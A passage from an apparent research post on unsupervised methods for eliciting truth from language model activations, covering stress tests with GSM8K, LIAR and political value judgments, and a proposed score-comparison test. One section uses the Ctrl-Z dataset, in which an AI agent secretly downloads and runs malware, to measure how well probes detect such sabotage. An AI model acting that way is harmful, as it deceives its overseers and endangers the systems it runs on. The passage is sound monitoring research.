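- probes from CCS and PCA, and probes with random directions
- an easy-to-hard probe, which learns from true labels on an easy task (which of two numbers is larger) and then has to judge harder questions
- ensembles of many probes, and combinations of unsupervised methods with the easy labels

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM, which takes much more compute. They also used the true labels to choose each unsupervised probe's orientation, which gave these probes some advantage.

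Their first dataset pairs a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and asks which is more correct. They then added a feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random:

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor in the prompt gives the same answer | a drop of more than 10 points |
| Unusual punctuation | a change of less than 5 points |
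| Past or future tense | a change of less than 2 points |

Each of these features gives a perfectly consistent labeling, so consistency can't explain why only the professor caused a large drop. The size condition from the two-feature model can explain this if the model represents agreement with the professor more strongly than correctness, and punctuation and tense less strongly than correctness. But Canavan and colleagues inferred how salient the features were from these same drops. A proper test would first measure the size of each feature in the activations, then predict which ones cause large drops.

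Normalizing each cluster of activations separately did not noticeably improve CCS or PCA when the professor was present.

Most methods also picked up more natural features that the prompt didn't ask about. The LIAR dataset labels political statements for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Every method mostly predicted political leaning when the prompt asked for it, but when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched political leaning better. On comments from news sites, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

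This also matters for ICM, because users steer it by naming a concept in the prompt. On LIAR, bootstrapping, the method most similar to ICM in these tests, produced labels that matched a different concept from the one named in the prompt. This may have happened because an 8-billion-parameter model may contain little information about whether a politician's statement is true. The same could happen with a stronger model on questions it can barely answer.

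The easy-to-hard probe failed on LIAR even though its training labels were true. A labeled anchor rules out a rival direction only if that direction mislabels it. The easy statements compare two numbers and have no political leaning, so a direction that combines truth with political leaning can fit all their labels and still mislabel the political statements.

### When the training set is unbalanced

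In the two-feature model, subtracting the average activations shrinks the variance of the truth feature when the answers are unbalanced. If 99% of the items have the same answer, truth keeps 4% of the variance it would have with balanced answers, so a rival feature only a fifth of truth's original size can have more variance. If all items have the same answer, the subtraction removes the truth feature entirely.

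The model therefore predicts that CCS and PCA should do equally badly when trained on only correct or only incorrect solutions. On GSM8K, Canavan and colleagues found that training on only correct solutions made both methods much worse, as expected, but training on only incorrect solutions worked as well as training on balanced data, or better. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the activations encode how wrong a solution looks. If incorrect solutions range from subtly to absurdly wrong, they still differ along the truth direction after the subtraction, whereas correct solutions may all look alike.

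The measure they used, AUROC, also doesn't capture some of the damage. It is the probability that a random correct item scores higher than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it misses the shift in the cutoff that the subtraction also causes when the data are unbalanced. A method could have a high AUROC and still give most items the wrong label.

Another dataset, Ctrl-Z, is closer to a real use. Each item is a sequence of ten computer commands in which an AI agent either does its assigned task or secretly downloads and runs malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use this training set. The probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the smaller one, less than CCS could achieve with balanced data.

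A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes the low scores on balanced data to other salient features, such as the length of the answers. Another feature could make the task too easy. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could tell many safe sequences from malicious ones by style, without detecting malice.

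### When some questions have no answer

A method that looks for the true labeling assumes that one exists. To see what happens when it doesn't, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgments, such as that the right to bear arms should count as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the politics. Their measure of this is

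$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

where $G$ and $P$ are the scores on mathematics and politics and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. Suppose half the mathematics scores are $+1$ and half are $-1$. Relative confidence is 100% if every political claim scores 0, and 50% if the political scores are also half $+1$ and half $-1$. If every political claim scores 4, because the method has separated the two subjects, it drops to 11%.

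Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics questions. Bootstrapping labeled all the politically liberal answers correct. CCS separated the mathematics questions from the political ones, which resembles the result of the experiment that put random words at the end of film reviews. Both halves of a contrast pair have the same subject, so the probe must have used the exclusive-or of subject and answer.

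Both objectives favor this overconfidence. For a question without an answer, a probe should output 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a CCS loss of 0.25, whereas an arbitrary but confident answer has a loss near zero. ICM has to label every item True or False. If the model considers the two equally likely given the other labels, the item lowers mutual predictability by one bit. A labeling that follows a political pattern avoids this reduction, so treating values as facts raises the score.

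### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues hoped that if the most salient feature isn't truth, one of the next most salient might be. They therefore added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the leading principal components. One version adds the probes one at a time and reverses a probe if it disagrees with the current total on more than half of the items. Another gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy number comparisons.

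The ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on the news comments. No method did well on all the challenges. Accuracy on the professor dataset fell when the probes were rescaled so that those with the largest scores would not dominate.

The ensembles may help so unreliably because of how they choose their weights. Scores along different principal components are uncorrelated on the training data, so a new component will often agree with the current total on close to half of the items. Whether the ensemble reverses that component then depends on small deviations from half. Agreement among the probes is also weak evidence of truth because they all use the same activations.

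The easy labels help more but don't isolate the best component. Each component's weight is proportional to $e^{(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)/0.1}$, so a component with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task gets 55 times the weight of one at chance. If the other 127 components are at chance, it still gets only 30% of the total weight. Giving more weight to the component that does best on number comparisons also won't help if a different component encodes truth on the harder questions.

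The remaining combination trains one probe with the CCS loss on the hard questions and true labels on the easy ones. The easy labels can establish which of the probe's outputs means "true" and rule out any rival that gets the easy questions wrong, but a rival that appears only in the hard questions still satisfies both the CCS loss and the easy labels.

### Comparing the scores directly

The accuracies in this section don't show whether the truth is the unique optimum, because accuracy measures only the labeling that a method returned. Accuracy can be high because the search stopped before reaching a false labeling that scores better, or because the method returned a false labeling that scores at least as well as the truth and agrees with it on most of the benchmark. Low accuracy can mean that a false labeling scores higher than the truth or that the search failed to find the highest-scoring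 labeling.

| | The search returns the truth | The search returns a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| The truth has the highest score | the method works as intended | a better search would help |
| A falsehood has the highest score | a better search would do harm | the objective needs to change |

Accuracy tells us only which column we are in. To find the row, we can take items with known answers and compute the score of the true labeling and of its strongest rivals under the same objective. The rivals should include:

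- the labeling that follows each competing feature, such as political leaning or the professor's answer
- the two constant labelings
- the labeling that the method returned
- the true labeling with the same number of errors as the returned one, placed at random

LIAR is well suited to this because its statements have labels for both truth and political leaning. We would choose a subset in which both labelings contain equally many Trues, so that a general preference for one word can't decide the result. Suppose that on 256 statements the model gives each label a geometric mean probability of 0.60 when the labels follow the truth and 0.85 when they follow political leaning. Mutual predictability is then −189 bits for the truth and −60 bits for political leaning. Neither labeling contains a contradiction, so the political labeling scores higher than the true one on ICM's objective, regardless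 of which labeling a particular search finds.

We should compute the joint log-probability $\chi$ as well, because the two scores can rank labelings differently. Qiu and colleagues write the difference between mutual predictability and $\chi$ as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log_2 P(y_i \mid \text{all other labels}) - \log_2 P(y_i \mid \text{earlier labels})\Big]$$

They compare mutual predictability to pseudo-likelihood, which physicists use in place of a joint probability because it is easier to compute. Mutual predictability and joint probability differ greatly for a rule to which the model initially assigns a low probability but which it can infer from enough examples. The sun labeling of the poems should therefore score much better on mutual predictability than on $\chi$. If it scores badly on both, the model can't infer the rule from examples.

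This test takes much less compute than running ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate that ICM's search needs at least $n/2$ runs of the model per item, or about 33,000 for 256 items. Scoring a given labeling of those items takes 256 runs for mutual predictability and one for $\chi$, though we should average over several orders of the items.

If even one rival labeling scores higher than the truth, the truth is not optimal for that model and dataset. If the truth scores higher than every rival on the list, a labeling that nobody thought of could still score higher. We can look for one by starting the search at the true labeling. If the search finds a labeling with a higher score, that labeling is a counterexample, and the items on which it differs from the truth may reveal which feature it follows. If the search finds none, that is evidence that the truth scores highest among nearby labelings.

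The stress tests used Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Newer models could change the result in either direction, because a stronger model may more clearly represent both the truth and what people believe. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also ran ICM on two sizes each of Qwen-3 and OLMo-3, and reports that ICM's labels can nearly replace human-labeled examples. But its tasks concern people's values, so it doesn't show whether the truth outscores a salient falsehood in these models. Running that comparison at several sizes within one model family would show whether the truth's lead over the highest-scoring false labeling grows or shrinks with size.
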